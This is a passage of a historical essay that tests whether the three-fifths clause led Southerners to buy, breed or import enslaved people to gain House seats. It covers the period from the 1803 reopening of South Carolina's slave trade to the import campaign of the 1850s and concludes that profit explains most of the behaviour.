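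Concannon Smith finds Shugerman's thesis convincing but concedes that there is "no direct evidence" for it. The thesis rests largely on timing and on the claim that lowcountry planters acted against their financial interest. The timing fits a commercial explanation just as well. Du Bois had already linked the repeal to Louisiana in 1896, and he saw the Purchase as a source of fortunes for planters and Charleston merchants. Morgan (2025), in *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*, also makes the Purchase central. He emphasizes the prospect of more demand for labor, with Charleston supplying New Orleans and Natchez, and he finds no consensus among state or national politicians that this was desirable.

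Reopening the trade was also probably not much of a sacrifice. A large new market in the West would tend to hold up the price of enslaved people even as ships brought in more, so planters had less to lose from open ports after the Louisiana Purchase than before it. By 1800 the lowcountry was also growing a good deal of cotton. O'Neill, in *The Road to Reaction*, concludes that cotton had by then merged the economic interests of the state's two rival sections.

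Some lowcountry men had also invested in the interior. David Ramsay, a Charleston physician and historian, publicly praised Louisiana's agricultural potential. He had invested his wife's $25,000 inheritance in a canal linking the up-country with Charleston, and he owned 7,000 acres in a cotton region of Georgia. Concannon Smith collected these facts to explain why Ramsay's medical society wanted to relax the port's yellow fever quarantine shortly before the trade reopened. They also suggest that a lowcountry man could expect to profit from the trade even while the value of his neighbors' slaves fell.

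Shugerman could still be right about some legislators. A planter who voted for repeal despite expecting a loss, and who had no western land or share in the slave trade, would be good evidence for Shugerman's view, particularly if the planter explained his vote in a letter. Without such evidence, the profits available in 1803 are enough to explain the repeal.

### What a seat would have cost

If South Carolinians had bought captives solely to gain one more House seat, they would have needed 55,000 additional enslaved people. Prices varied with age, sex and health, so any single price is a simplification, but at an assumed $300 per captive, the purchase would have cost $16.5 million. It would have cost $11 million at $200 each and $22 million at $400.

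The United States paid $15 million for Louisiana, according to the Searchable Museum's *Codifying Slavery*. At any price above $273 a person, buying enough enslaved people to gain one House seat would have cost more than that territory, which doubled the size of the country.

Planters bought captives to grow cotton or rice, and the state got its fraction of a House seat without paying extra for it. The effect of this credit toward representation can be compared with that of a tax Congress debated, ten dollars on each imported captive, which was the most the Constitution allowed. Supporters claimed only that the tax would slightly check the trade, and opponents argued that it was too small to stop it. If a tax of that size would have had so little effect on imports, a reward of the same size presumably would have had little effect too. For the credit to be worth even ten dollars a head, South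 Carolinians would have had to value one additional House seat at $550,000 (55,000 captives × $10). That reward would also have gone to the state's voters collectively, while the tax would have fallen on the trade itself.

This makes the credit look minor as a reason for buying people. It is weaker evidence about the legislature, which did not have to pay for the captives. Its members had to weigh the risk of revolt, the debts of planters who bought too many people, and the anger of other states. A seat might have mattered to a legislator who was otherwise undecided. But the merchants' behavior in the final months suggests that they cared about profit. They landed several thousand people just before the deadline and, according to Butler, some held captives back for months in 1808 in the hope that prices would rise.

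### The other slave states kept their ports closed

Every slave state received the same credit for each enslaved person, yet by 1798 all of them had banned imports from Africa, so the credit was not enough to keep a port open. North Carolina banned them in 1794 and Georgia in 1798. Georgia is the best comparison with South Carolina because it also had cotton land and planters who wanted labor, and its legal imports had been substantial in the years before the ban. Georgia did not reopen its ports when South Carolina did.

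However, Georgia may have held back because its planters could get captives overland from South Carolina. Members of Congress accused the state of taking part in the trade while being ashamed to admit it. Captives brought in overland still counted for Georgia at the next census. The ban may therefore have kept few people out of the state, and if so, it is weaker evidence of how Georgians valued seats than it first appears.

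As delegates had noted in 1787, slaveholders in Virginia and Maryland stood to profit when imports stopped. Wood (2022), in *Abolitionists, Congress, and the Atlantic Slave Trade*, explains that they were already selling people southward in the 1780s. Each sale to another state lowered the count that set the home state's representation. A state that put its representation first would have wanted to keep these people and import others, but the Upper South sold them and opposed imports. Some white residents there wanted the enslaved population to shrink. According to the History News Network, they could hope after 1808 to make their region whiter by selling people to the cotton states.

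North Carolina had closed its own ports, and in December 1804 its legislature proposed that the states give Congress the power to prohibit the trade without waiting for 1808. Massachusetts, Vermont, New Hampshire and Maryland responded, and the House received a proposed constitutional amendment, which failed. North Carolina might well have wanted to protect its influence by stopping South Carolina from adding to its counted population. But North Carolina could also have competed by importing people itself, and it preferred to end the trade for everyone.

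Planters in the new Territory of Orleans pressed hard for enslaved labor even though the territory had no voting representative in the House, so additional captives would bring it no seats, at least until statehood. When Congress restricted the supply in 1804, officials reported that residents would see the prohibition as a serious blow to commerce and agriculture. Congress relented the next year and let slaveholders bring in enslaved people from the states.

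### Southern votes for the ban of 1807

The Constitution allowed Congress to ban the trade from 1808 but, as Prologue Magazine points out, did not require a ban. Southern members could therefore have tried to keep the trade open. If they had valued captives mainly for adding to the South's representation, this would have been the time to resist, since a ban would end imports to every slave state at once.

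Southern members did not put up that kind of resistance. The House passed the ban 113 to 5 in February 1807, so at most five Southerners voted against it. *Ending the Slave Trade (2010)* describes most Southern planters as favoring an end to imports by then. As in 1787, those with enslaved people to sell stood to gain from a smaller supply. Some Southern members may also have voted for the ban because they expected smugglers to evade it. Du Bois found that they readily admitted in debate that people would break the law on a large scale, and he doubted that they expected it to end the trade completely.

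Southerners fought much harder over the details. Peter Early of Georgia and John Randolph of Virginia attacked limits on the coastal trade in enslaved people between states, and Southern members got the death penalty for slave traders reduced to fines and prison. The longest dispute was over what to do with Africans whom smugglers brought in after the ban. Northern members wanted to free them, perhaps after some years of indentured labor, or to remove them from the country. Early warned that Southerners would never inform on smugglers if doing so freed Africans among them. An amendment to bar the sale of anyone as a slave under the act tied 60 to 60, with the six Southern states solidly against it. The Speaker, Nathaniel Macon of North Carolina, cast the deciding vote to defeat it. The final act left the captives' fate to the states.

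Representation gave Southerners a reason to vote the other way on that amendment. Free people counted in full, even those bound to service for a term of years, so an African freed and allowed to stay in Georgia would have added 1 to the state's count, while one sold there as a slave would have added 0.6. Southern members were willing to accept the smaller count to keep Africans enslaved, though too few people were involved to decide a seat, and some of the Northern proposals would have removed the Africans from the South altogether. Du Bois's long summary of the arguments covers enforcement, property rights and the fear of free Black people, but does not mention seats in the House.

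## Births, sales and new slave states, 1808 to 1860

After the federal ban on importing enslaved people took effect in 1808, births became almost the only way to enlarge the enslaved population, and a newborn added as much to a state's count as an adult. Smugglers still landed some captives, but far too few to explain the population's growth. The census counted 1.19 million enslaved people in 1810 and 3.95 million in 1860, an increase of about 2.4 percent a year.

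| Census | Enslaved population | Growth since the previous census | Enslaved people per House seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1.19 million | | 58,333 |
| 1820 | 1.54 million | 29% | 66,667 |
| 1830 | 2.01 million | 31% | 79,500 |
| 1840 | 2.49 million | 24% | 117,800 |
| 1850 | 3.20 million | 29% | about 155,000 |
| 1860 | 3.95 million | 23% | over 200,000 |

This growth did little more than preserve the House seats the South gained from counting enslaved people. The enslaved population was 2.7 times as large in 1850 as in 1810, but it accounted for roughly 20 seats at both dates, because the free population had grown even faster and Congress had raised the number of people per seat.

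### Amar's claim

The best-known modern version of the charge comes from Akhil Reed Amar, a professor of constitutional law at Yale. His book *America's Constitution: A Biography* (2005), excerpted in *Congressional History I* (2018), calls the extra influence of slaveholding regions "a political gift that kept giving. And growing." *Clothed with the Legitimate Authority of the People* (Whittington, 2005) summarizes the book's further argument that people freed by a slave state would probably leave it, so the three-fifths clause gave the state an incentive to keep the people it held and add to their number. Amar made the charge most bluntly in a later essay for Time, *The Troubling Reason the Electoral College Exists* (2016), where he wrote that the more people a slave state "bought or bred, the more electoral votes it would receive."

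This arithmetic is right about births but only half right about purchases after 1808, when nearly everyone for sale was already in the United States. If a Mississippi planter bought someone from Virginia, Mississippi's count rose by 0.6 and Virginia's fell by 0.6, so the South as a whole gained nothing in the House.

The historian Jack Rakove, reviewing the book in The Nation's *Letter of the Law*, objected that Amar implied an effect on behavior for which "there is no evidence." He was writing mainly about imports before 1808. He doubted that any slaveowner would have made a purchase depend on "so distant and personally immaterial a benefit," and added that the states of the Upper South never considered discouraging sales to the cotton states on such grounds.

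Amar also proposed an alternative that the Convention might have adopted, which *The three-fifths Clause* (2009) quotes. Enslaved people would have counted at four-fifths in 1790, three-fifths in 1800, and so on down to nothing after 1820. The South would have kept its early security without a lasting reward for slavery. Rising apportionment ratios had a similar but weaker effect, since by 1840 each enslaved person added less than half as much of a House seat as in 1800. Yet the enslaved population grew faster in the 1840s, just after the steepest fall in that share, than in the 1830s. But the higher ratios also reduced the share of a seat that each free person added, so an enslaved person still counted for three-fifths as much as a free one. A politician who thought in those terms might not have noticed any change.

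### The dispute over deliberate breeding

Abolitionists accused slaveholders, especially in the Upper South, of breeding people for sale. The economic historian Richard Sutch defined the practice as interference by owners in the sexual lives of enslaved people that was meant to increase births and did. In *Slave Breeding* (1986), he writes that some slaveholders angrily denied the charge, while others boasted in private of their "breeders."

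Early historians mostly sided with the owners. Collins (1904) argued that bankruptcy and similar troubles forced most sales, and that raising people for sale would not have paid. Later researchers found evidence in newspapers and plantation records of owners who valued fertile women highly, offered mothers rewards, and sometimes punished women who had too few children. Some formerly enslaved people described forced matings, and one, Maggie Stenhouse, recalled that owners rented men for this.

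Testimony of this kind shows that breeding happened but not how common it was. In *The Economics of African American Slavery*, Sutch (2018) looked for an answer in the 1860 census returns of 2,588 farms with enslaved workers. He divided the number of children under 15 by the years that the women on each farm had spent at fertile ages, giving more weight to the most fertile years. He reports 323 children per thousand such years in the states that sold people and 260 in the states that bought them. South Carolina's figure was 355, and the highest known for any population was 371, in the Cocos-Keeling Islands in the Indian Ocean.

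Early marriage and enough food could have produced rates like these without interference. Such rates also left owners little room to raise births per woman. An owner could still raise births per worker by holding more women than men, since both worked in the fields. Across the selling states, the numbers of men and women aged 15 to 39 were almost equal, but on farms that had any women, there were 1.3 women for every man. Many of the remaining men worked outside agriculture or were the only enslaved person on a farm. Among selling-state farms with at least five women, a third had more than three women for every two men. Owners benefited from the imbalance, because farms with two or three women per man had over a third more children per adult than farms with equal numbers.

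Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman had called slave breeding a myth in *Time on the Cross* (1974), a much-disputed economic history of slavery. Engerman suggested that leaving families alone might have been the best way to raise the birth rate, and women had more children on farms where the sexes were balanced. Sutch answered that an owner with money tied up in a given number of workers cared about the number of children per adult rather than per woman. Fogel and Engerman thought that women on the unbalanced farms often had husbands on neighboring ones, but Sutch pointed to a study by Ann Patton Malone that found few such marriages in Louisiana.

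Sutch thought that breeding probably raised the growth rate of the enslaved population, although only a minority of owners practiced it. In both sides' accounts, the owners' motive was money. Sutch saw children as a by-product of the farm, not its main purpose, and the treatment of infants fits that view. He suggested that owners made mothers wean early to get them back to the fields. Early weaning shortened the interval before the next pregnancy, but infant mortality was appalling, and a baby who died before the census was not counted.

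The regional difference in fertility also suggests that the credit was not the motive. A birth in Virginia added as much to the count as a birth in Mississippi, yet women in the selling states had more children. Sutch argues that owners there depended more on the value of children because their land was poorer. He also checked whether traders had created the difference by selecting childless women and concluded that they had not.

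### What a birth was worth to an owner

Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, two economists whose 1958 article began the modern study of slavery's profits, estimated what an owner earned from buying an enslaved person. For a man, they counted the cotton he would produce over his expected life, minus the cost of his upkeep. For a woman, they counted her cotton and the children she would bear. They then calculated the annual return that would justify each purchase price. The return was 4.5 to 6.5 percent for men on typical land and 7 to 8 percent for women. Other investments at the time paid about 6 to 8 percent.

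At the prices planters paid, buying women would have been a poor investment without the women's children, so buyers were paying in advance for births. The children added to an owner's wealth whether the owner sold them or kept them on the plantation. Conrad and Meyer thought the growing enslaved population was "probably the most important" product of the exhausted land in the older states.

The political reward for a birth was tiny by comparison. A prime field hand sold for about $1,800 in New Orleans in 1860. Even if a House seat were worth $550,000, which would have made the representation credit for each enslaved person worth $10 in 1803, that credit would have been worth only $4.67 after the 1840 census. The state's voters shared the credit, while the owner kept the child. Slaveholders therefore had ample reason to want births whether or not enslaved people counted toward representation.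 Politicians may well have welcomed the extra seats, but they didn't need to offer owners anything to encourage births.

### Sales that lowered a state's own count

The trade between states is a better test, because each person sold out of Virginia brought the seller cash but reduced the population counted toward Virginia's House seats. In *Slavery and Forced Migration in the Antebellum South*, Pargas cites an estimate that at least 875,000 people were forced from the Upper South to the Lower South between 1820 and 1860. At the ratio in force after the 1840 census, that many enslaved people counted for 7.4 House seats, excluding any children they later had. According to *Economics of American Negro Slavery*, Virginia went from about 78 enslaved people for every 100 whites in 1820 to 47 by 1860, while Mississippi went from about 78 to 123.

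Some of these people moved west with their owners, who had no reason to protect the representation of a state they were leaving. Fogel and Engerman estimated that about 84 percent moved this way, but later estimates were much lower. Sutch compared the 1850 and 1860 censuses and found that people who were roughly 15 to 24 when they moved had left at much higher rates than anyone else, whereas owners moving whole plantations would have taken people of all ages. Using the same kind of evidence, Jonathan Pritchett calculated that traders had bought about half of those who crossed state lines, and Michael Tadman put the share at 60 to 70 percent. On Tadman's figures, a teenager in 1850 had a 12 to 16 percent chance of being sold to a trader within ten years in Maryland, and an 11 to 14 percent chance in Virginia.

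No state in the Upper South seems to have tried to stop these sales to protect its seats. Several states took steps that lowered their own counts. Amar is right that a state could lose electoral votes when the people it freed moved away, but from 1806 Virginia required most newly freed people to leave within a year. A free person who stayed would have counted in full. In 1832 Maryland set aside up to $200,000 to send free Black residents to Africa.

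Some of the buying states also restricted imports of enslaved people. Mississippi's 1832 constitution barred traders from bringing enslaved people into the state for sale from May 1833, though settlers could still bring their own. The ban was poorly enforced, but a state eager for a larger count would hardly have adopted it. Its supporters feared revolt and disliked so much money going to the Upper South.

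### Virginia's debates of 1829 to 1832

Rakove says that the Upper South never considered limiting slave sales for the sake of representation, but this is a specialist's judgment in a book review, and he cites no debates to support it. If he is wrong, the evidence is most likely to be in Virginia, where politicians argued about both representation and slavery for much of the period from 1829 to 1832.

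A convention met in October 1829 to rewrite the state constitution. Delegates from the western counties, where few people were enslaved, wanted to divide seats in the legislature by white population. Eastern planters wanted slave property to count in some form. Madison suggested the federal three-fifths ratio as a compromise, but the convention settled on a fixed number of seats for each region. Although the easterners valued the representation they could gain by counting enslaved people, traders kept buying people in their region, which was the one with people to sell.

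The second debate followed Nat Turner's revolt of August 1831, in which enslaved people killed more than 50 whites in southeastern Virginia. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the president, proposed that children born to enslaved mothers from July 1840 should become state property as adults, and that the state should hire them out to pay for their removal from Virginia. He complained that Virginians were raising people for market like cattle. If Virginia had eventually lost its whole enslaved population, it would have lost 5.9 of its 21 U.S. House seats, based on the 1830 census (469,757 × 0.6 / 47,700). Opponents of the plan emphasized property rights and expense. In January 1832 the House of Delegates rejected a motion to act against slavery by 73 votes to 58. The 58 members in the minority were prepared to begin a process that could have lost the state more than a quarter of its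 seats in Congress, though many of them represented western counties and had little to lose from emancipation themselves.

Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published a defense of slavery in response to the debate. He estimated that Virginia sent more than 6,000 enslaved people a year to other states, and he regarded the trade as a source of wealth. Over ten years, 60,000 departures would have taken 36,000 from the state's count, or three-quarters of a House seat at the ratio then in force. Some delegate in these years may well have complained of losing representation through the trade. Such a speech would disprove Rakove's "never," but Virginia still let the sales go on.

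### States that counted enslaved people for their own legislatures

Whittington notes that some slave states adopted versions of the federal ratio for their own legislatures. This gave slaveholding counties extra seats at the expense of other counties in the same state. The incentive was stronger than the federal one because the reward was local. A planter who sold ten people to a trader reduced the representation of his own county, where he knew many of the voters.

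If that mattered, states that counted enslaved people should have sold fewer of them. Sutch ranked the exporting states by the share of their enslaved population that left during the 1850s. The table lists that ranking beside each state constitution's rule for dividing seats in the lower house.

| State, from highest share leaving to lowest | How it divided seats in the lower house |
|---|---|
| Maryland | By population, counting enslaved people in full |
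| Kentucky | By number of voters |
| South Carolina | Half by white population, half by taxes paid |
| Virginia | By white population |
| Tennessee | By number of voters |
| North Carolina | By free population plus three-fifths of enslaved people |
| Georgia | Partly by population, counting three-fifths of enslaved people |

The quality of the land explains the order of the table better than the incentive does. Maryland gave the largest credit of all, yet it lost the largest share, between 20 and 33 percent in a decade. It had worn-out tobacco fields and a port from which traders shipped people to New Orleans. North Carolina and Georgia used the three-fifths ratio and lost the smallest shares, which fits the incentive, but Georgia also had cotton land where enslaved workers were profitable.

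Amar says many states also used the credit internally by drawing congressional districts that favored slaveholding regions, so the South's House members came disproportionately from plantation counties. This increased slaveholders' power without enslaving more people.

### Missouri

Southern politicians rarely mentioned seats in Congress when discussing births or sales, but they talked about them freely when discussing new states. In February 1819 James Tallmadge, a New York congressman, moved to admit Missouri only if it barred the entry of more enslaved people and freed those born there once they reached 25. Rufus King, who had attacked the three-fifths count at the Convention and was now a senator from New York, said that the original states had accepted the count as the price of union and had to honor it. He considered extending it to new states beyond the Mississippi an injustice that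 the North had never agreed to.

The House passed a bill restricting slavery in Missouri by 91 votes to 82 on March 1, 1820. The Senate refused the restriction, and on March 2 the House dropped it by 90 votes to 87, in a compromise that barred slavery from the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of Missouri's southern border. Marquette University's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) argues that the clause made little difference to the first vote, since 32 of the 39 members who did not vote were Northerners and more of them would have turned out if the result had been in doubt. But it mainly compares the actual House with one apportioned by counting enslaved people in full. Compared with not counting them at all, the clause gave the South well over a dozen extra members, far more than the three-vote margin on March 2. Without those members, the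 restriction would have survived if everyone else had voted the same way.

Charles Pinckney, a South Carolina congressman and cousin of Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, wrote home on the night of that vote, predicting that the result would soon give the South six or perhaps eight more senators. The record on births and on the reopening of the slave trade contains no similar private admission. Pinckney wanted the power, but he expected to get it from new states rather than from a larger enslaved population, and the three-fifths clause did not affect the number of senators.

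Counting enslaved people had little bearing on Missouri's place in the House either. The 1820 census found about 66,600 people there, of whom 10,200 were enslaved. Counted at three-fifths, they added 6,100 to the state's count, bringing it to 62,500. At 40,000 people per seat, Missouri was entitled to one House member, and it would have had one without counting them. As a state, it also got two senators regardless of its population.

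Southerners distinguished between spreading slavery and enlarging it. Jefferson argued in 1820 that moving enslaved people from one state to another would not enslave anyone new, and he thought that spreading them over more land would even make emancipation easier. The move itself did not enslave anyone new, but new cotton land raised the demand for workers. This made children more valuable to owners in the older states and gave those owners more reason to encourage births. It is hard to say how strong this effect was, because more land also meant more cotton, which pushed down the crop's price.

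The credit may have helped to enlarge slavery indirectly. Rael attributes the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which cleared Native land for plantations, to the South's extra votes in the House. Whether or not Southern members wanted a larger count, they could use the votes they already had to open land their constituents wanted for cotton. The enslaved population could then grow because slavery was more profitable.

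### Texas and the price of a senator

Mexico outlawed slavery in 1829, but American settlers kept bringing enslaved people into its province of Texas, which declared independence in 1836. Many planters saw Texas as a way to expand slavery and strengthen their own position, according to the American Social History Project's *The Spread of Slavery and the Crisis of Southern Society, 1836-1848*. In 1837 a committee of the Mississippi legislature argued that annexation would give the South equal weight in Congress and a lasting guarantee of protection. In 1843 John Quincy Adams and twelve other congressmen warned the free states that annexation would have this result. Congress annexed Texas in 1845 and allowed up to four more states to be formed from its territory. If Texas had agreed to all four, it would have become five states with ten senators.

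Annexing Texas added perhaps 30,000 enslaved people to the American count without enslaving anyone new. It was like redrawing a ward to take in a prison, though it was on a vastly larger scale and led to a war with Mexico. By the 1850 census Texas had 58,000 enslaved people, who together counted for 0.37 of a House seat. The number had grown partly because slaveholders had brought more people from states where they were already counted.

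Florida, which became a state in the same year, shows that slave states could gain seats in the Senate with far fewer people than in the House. It had only 54,477 people at the 1840 census, nearly half of them enslaved. Statehood gave it two senators and, with them, two electoral votes. The existing slave states would have needed 235,600 more enslaved people to gain two House seats through births. Those two seats would have been less than 1 percent of the House, while two senators were nearly 4 percent of the Senate. The new state didn't need many enslaved people, as long as its white voters chose senators who would defend slavery.

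The South lost its equality in the Senate in 1850, when California was admitted as a free state. The University of Texas at Austin's *Slavery in a Capitalist World* describes how Southern leaders had by then also come to fear that the Upper South would turn to free labor. If Maryland or Virginia abandoned slavery, the South could lose the support of all that state's House members and both its senators, far more than the fraction of a House seat that left the state with each year's sales of enslaved people. Most of these leaders wanted to respond by expanding westward, although new plantations in the West would have drawn still more enslaved people out of the Upper South.

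## The campaign of the 1850s to import more enslaved people

Imports from Africa would have let slaveholders settle the West without taking enslaved people from Virginia and Maryland. But Congress had banned the trade from 1808 and in 1820 had made it piracy, punishable by death. In August 1853 Leonidas Spratt, the editor of the Charleston *Standard*, proposed reopening it. He first argued that the South needed population and that white newcomers were competing with enslaved workers for jobs. Within five years he was also arguing that imports would give the South more seats in Congress, the motive Luther Martin had predicted in 1787.

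### The governor's message and the committee reports

Other South Carolinians soon took up the idea. Du Bois reports that in 1854 a grand jury in the Williamsburg district called the federal ban a public grievance. Governor James Hopkins Adams then recommended reopening the trade in his annual message to the legislature in 1856. Du Bois gives that date, and Osborne, in *South Carolina Governor James Adams calls for the reinstitution of the African slave trade*, cites an almanac printed in 1857 that already reported the message. John Adger, in *A Review of Reports to the Legislature of S.C.* (1858), misdates it to December 1857.

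In Adger's summary, Adams began by arguing that the world wanted more cotton than the South could grow, because planters had enough land but too few workers. He said the resulting high price would encourage growers in India and Algeria, who might in time destroy the South's partial monopoly. Cheap workers from Africa would allow larger crops at lower prices. Adams also objected that a law treating the slave trade as piracy implied that the people Southerners already held were plunder. He added only toward the end that more enslaved people would help restore the South to "an equality of power in the general government."

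The South Carolina House referred the message to a committee of seven, and six members endorsed it in 1857. Their report, Bryan's *Report of the Special Committee of the House of Representatives*, was again mainly about cotton. According to Adger, the majority claimed that the state had five million acres of good land lying uncultivated and had lost at least 130,000 enslaved people to the West since 1820. They thought planters with enough cheap labor could profitably sell cotton at 10 cents a pound instead of 15, saving buyers of a normal crop $78 million. They also forecast that the South would be short 600,000 enslaved workers by 1878.

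The majority gave what Adger called "a mere glance" to the contest for new states. They warned that the North was gaining 400,000 to 500,000 European immigrants a year and would settle the territories first. They could have made more of representation. The state's House delegation had shrunk from nine members in the 1820s to six. After the 1850 census, each House seat represented about 93,000 counted people, so the 130,000 enslaved people who had left the state, counted at three-fifths, were worth 0.84 of a seat. Adger's long summary mentions these people only as lost labor.

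In *Report of Special Committee*, a separate committee report by A. Mazyck also called for resuming the trade and proposed declaring the federal ban "unconstitutional, null and void." But the legislature did not adopt Adams's proposal. It tabled the House committee's reports without discussion and had them printed together.

In *Report of the minority of the Special Committee of Seven* (1857), J. Johnston Pettigrew, the committee's only dissenter, answered three arguments for reopening the trade: that it would make cotton cheaper, replace workers lost to the West, and help white men who owned no enslaved people. Adger called these "all the arguments for re-opening the trade." If seats in Congress had been important to the committee's case, Pettigrew would presumably have answered that argument too.

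### Spratt's argument about seats

Spratt gave representation much more weight, putting political power first among the benefits of imports in *Foreign Slave Trade* (1858), a pamphlet of his newspaper articles. He wrote that the North had a majority of two in the Senate and more than fifty in the House, and gained 350,000 people a year from abroad. Every 50,000 enslaved people brought to the South, he argued, would give it "the right to 30,000 votes in the National Legislature."

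The three-fifths rule does give 30,000, but these were people added to the count, not votes in Congress. At the Constitution's original ratio, they would have added exactly one seat. By the time Spratt wrote, they would have added about a third of a seat, and a whole seat required about 155,000 enslaved people. Spratt didn't give the ratio then in force or mention the census due in 1860. Anyone landed after that census would have added nothing to the South's seats until after the census of 1870.

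He expected imports to attract white people too. He argued that four million enslaved people supported six million whites, so each new slave "might be said to bring his master with him." By that reasoning, each new slave would add 1.6 to the count instead of 0.6.

Spratt also wanted more senators for the South. He claimed that 10,000 Africans, sold at $150 each, would have won Kansas for slavery, because its antislavery settlers would have bought them and become slavery's defenders. He thought the South could then take more states in Texas, New Mexico and Lower California. Alexander Stephens, a Georgia congressman who later became vice president of the Confederacy, likewise told his constituents in a farewell address that "slave states cannot be made without Africans."

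On December 13, 1858, Spratt took the argument to the South Carolina House in a speech printed as *Speech upon the Foreign Slave Trade*. His resolutions asked only that Congress give up its control over the trade, but he made clear that he would then oppose any state ban. He explicitly stated the motive that the three-fifths clause created, calling imports "the only road to political power" and promising "a direct increase of representation in the national legislature."

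Spratt, however, was speaking in public to persuade people who had different reasons to want imports. He also promised planters higher land values and tradesmen cheaper labor. He told white men who owned nobody that they could afford to buy a slave at close to the cost of importation, at a time when an able-bodied enslaved worker cost about $1,000 in the South. This last promise also had a political purpose. Spratt feared that white laborers would use their votes to push enslaved workers out of jobs, as he thought they were already doing in Maryland, Missouri and the larger Southern cities. He expected them to vote to protect slavery if they became owners, and this motive for enlarging the enslaved population did not depend on the three-fifths clause.

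### What the proposed imports would have gained

The numbers that people mentioned in the campaign differed enormously. The table converts them into House seats at 93,000 counted people per seat.

| Proposal or estimate | Africans | House seats |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana bill to import "apprentices" | 2,500 | 0.03 |
| Spratt's number for winning Kansas | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| Stephen Douglas's estimate of people smuggled in during 1859 | 15,000 | 0.10 |
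| Spratt's example | 50,000 | 0.32 |
| Shortage forecast by the South Carolina committee | 600,000 | 3.9 |
| Spratt's suggested addition to the South's labor force | 1,000,000 | 6.5 |

These figures are upper limits for the larger proposals. Congress had fixed the size of the House before the 1850 census, so a large increase in the South's count would also have raised the number of people needed for each seat.

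Importing even a million captives would have left the South far behind the North in the count under the three-fifths rule. On Spratt's figures, the North had 16 million people and the South had 10 million, of whom 4 million were enslaved. The South's count was 6 million + (4 million × 0.6) = 8.4 million, or 7.6 million less than the North's. To close the gap with enslaved people alone, the South would have had to import 12.7 million more. Spratt put the total number of Africans ever brought to the South at 400,000. If every captive had attracted one additional white person, as he hoped, the South would still have needed 4.75 million captives.

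Immigration made the task harder each year. To match 350,000 free immigrants a year, the South would have had to import 583,000 enslaved people. Spratt cited a British estimate of 1840 that the whole transatlantic slave trade carried 150,000 a year. If all of those captives had gone to the South, they would have added roughly one House seat a year, while immigration was adding nearly four to the North. Reopening the trade was hopeless as a plan for winning the House, but it made more sense for winning the Senate, where one more slave state would have erased the Northern majority that Spratt described.

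### The commercial conventions

The campaign's progress is easiest to follow in the Southern Commercial Convention, an annual meeting that Du Bois considered fairly representative of a large part of Southern opinion. He gives these results:

| Meeting | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1855 | Have Southern congressmen seek repeal of the slave-trade laws | Sent to a committee, which did not report it |
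| Savannah, 1856 | The same | Delegates refused to debate it, 67 to 18, but appointed a committee to collect facts |
| Knoxville, 1857 | Appoint a new committee on reopening the trade | Rejected 48 to 44, then a similar motion passed 52 to 40 |
| Montgomery, 1858 | Spratt's report in favor of reopening | Tabled until the next meeting |
| Vicksburg, 1859 | Repeal all state and federal laws against the trade | Passed 40 to 19 |

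The Montgomery convention also resolved that no state should try to reopen the trade while that state remained in the Union. William Yancey of Alabama wanted the federal bans repealed but did not ask the states to begin importing. He asked why a man could buy people in Virginia and take them to New Orleans, but could not buy them in Cuba or Africa. Roger Pryor of Virginia called Spratt's report a proposal to dissolve the Union.

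The vote at Vicksburg overstates how far opinion had moved. Virginia, Maryland, Kentucky and North Carolina either sent nobody or had withdrawn, and about a dozen of the more conservative delegates walked out after others threatened violence. Tennessee and Florida voted no. South Carolina, where the campaign began, split four to four. The convention seems to have given each state as many votes as it had in the Electoral College, since the totals match for every state that voted except Alabama. If so, states received extra votes for their enslaved people when deciding whether to import more.

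Members of Congress were more cautious. In December 1856, 57 Southern members refused to condemn reopening the slave trade as shocking to moral sentiment, but only eight refused to call it unwise and inexpedient. Many of them evidently wanted to defend slavery against Northern criticism but did not want to reopen the trade.

Several states came close to acting anyway. In Georgia, an attempt to remove the state constitution's ban on the trade failed by one vote. In 1858 the Louisiana House passed a bill that would have let a company import 2,500 Africans as "apprentices" bound for at least fifteen years, but it fell two votes short in the state senate. Howell Cobb, the U.S. secretary of the treasury and a Georgian, refused a Charleston firm's application to bring in African "emigrants," because importing them as slaves would break federal law and importing them as free people would break South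 Carolina's.

Apprentices would have brought the South more representation than slaves, because people bound for a term of years counted in full. Anyone who mainly wanted seats could have used this to argue for apprenticeship. The advocates Du Bois describes recommended it because they thought it was a legal way around the federal ban. At Vicksburg they admitted they had not settled what would happen to the apprentices when their terms ended.

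In April 1859 eighteen men advertised in a Mississippi newspaper to buy 1,000 Africans aged 14 to 20, at $300 each. At that price, enough captives to add one House seat would have cost $46.5 million. The buyers wanted "likely, sound, and healthy" people, as planters looking for workers would. Du Bois thought smuggling increased so much in the 1850s that it almost amounted to reopening the trade, but the evidence for smuggling on that scale is mostly boasts, newspaper reports and estimates like Douglas's.

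### Owners who stood to lose

Slaveholders had a great deal of money invested in the people they already held, and imports threatened to lower those people's market price. Pettigrew used the example of adding 100,000 Africans to South Carolina's 400,000 enslaved people. If we assume an average price of $500, a fall of only 10 percent would have cost the state's slaveholders $20 million. In return, the state would have gained about two-thirds of a House seat.

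Spratt answered that imports would provide cheap labor without reducing the value of trained workers, who could teach the newcomers. But his own example contradicts this. He imagined a plantation worth $10,000, with $7,000 in slaves and $3,000 in land. If the slaves cost only $3,000, he wrote, the land would be worth $7,000. A planter who owned both would break even. Someone with land and no slaves would gain, and someone whose wealth was almost entirely in slaves would lose more than half of it.

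Sellers in Virginia and Maryland were in that last position, since they profited from the high prices that cotton planters paid. Du Bois saw the campaign as a revolt by the cotton states against the states that supplied their labor. He thought this division did more than moral feeling to stop the campaign, because the cotton states needed the Upper South's political support. Virginia alone had 13 House members. The cotton states would have had to import about two million people to gain that many seats. Anyone who cared about the South's power in Congress therefore had a good reason not to antagonize Virginia.

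Buyers also had doubts about reopening the African slave trade. Jefferson Davis of Mississippi denied that the trade was inhuman or sinful, but he opposed reopening it in his own state because he feared that too many Africans would arrive. He did not want a larger enslaved population there, even though it would have raised the state's count. He made an exception for Texas, New Mexico and any territory the country might acquire farther south, where slaveholders still needed people to settle the land.

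Pettigrew also predicted that newly enslaved Africans would be harder to control and would corrupt the people already in the state. He expected that white families would no longer feel safe on isolated plantations and that owners would return to the chains and mutilations of the colonial period. Because the newcomers would be less productive, he calculated that it would take 10.2 million of them to halve the price of the South's crops. He meant this to show that the scheme was absurd.

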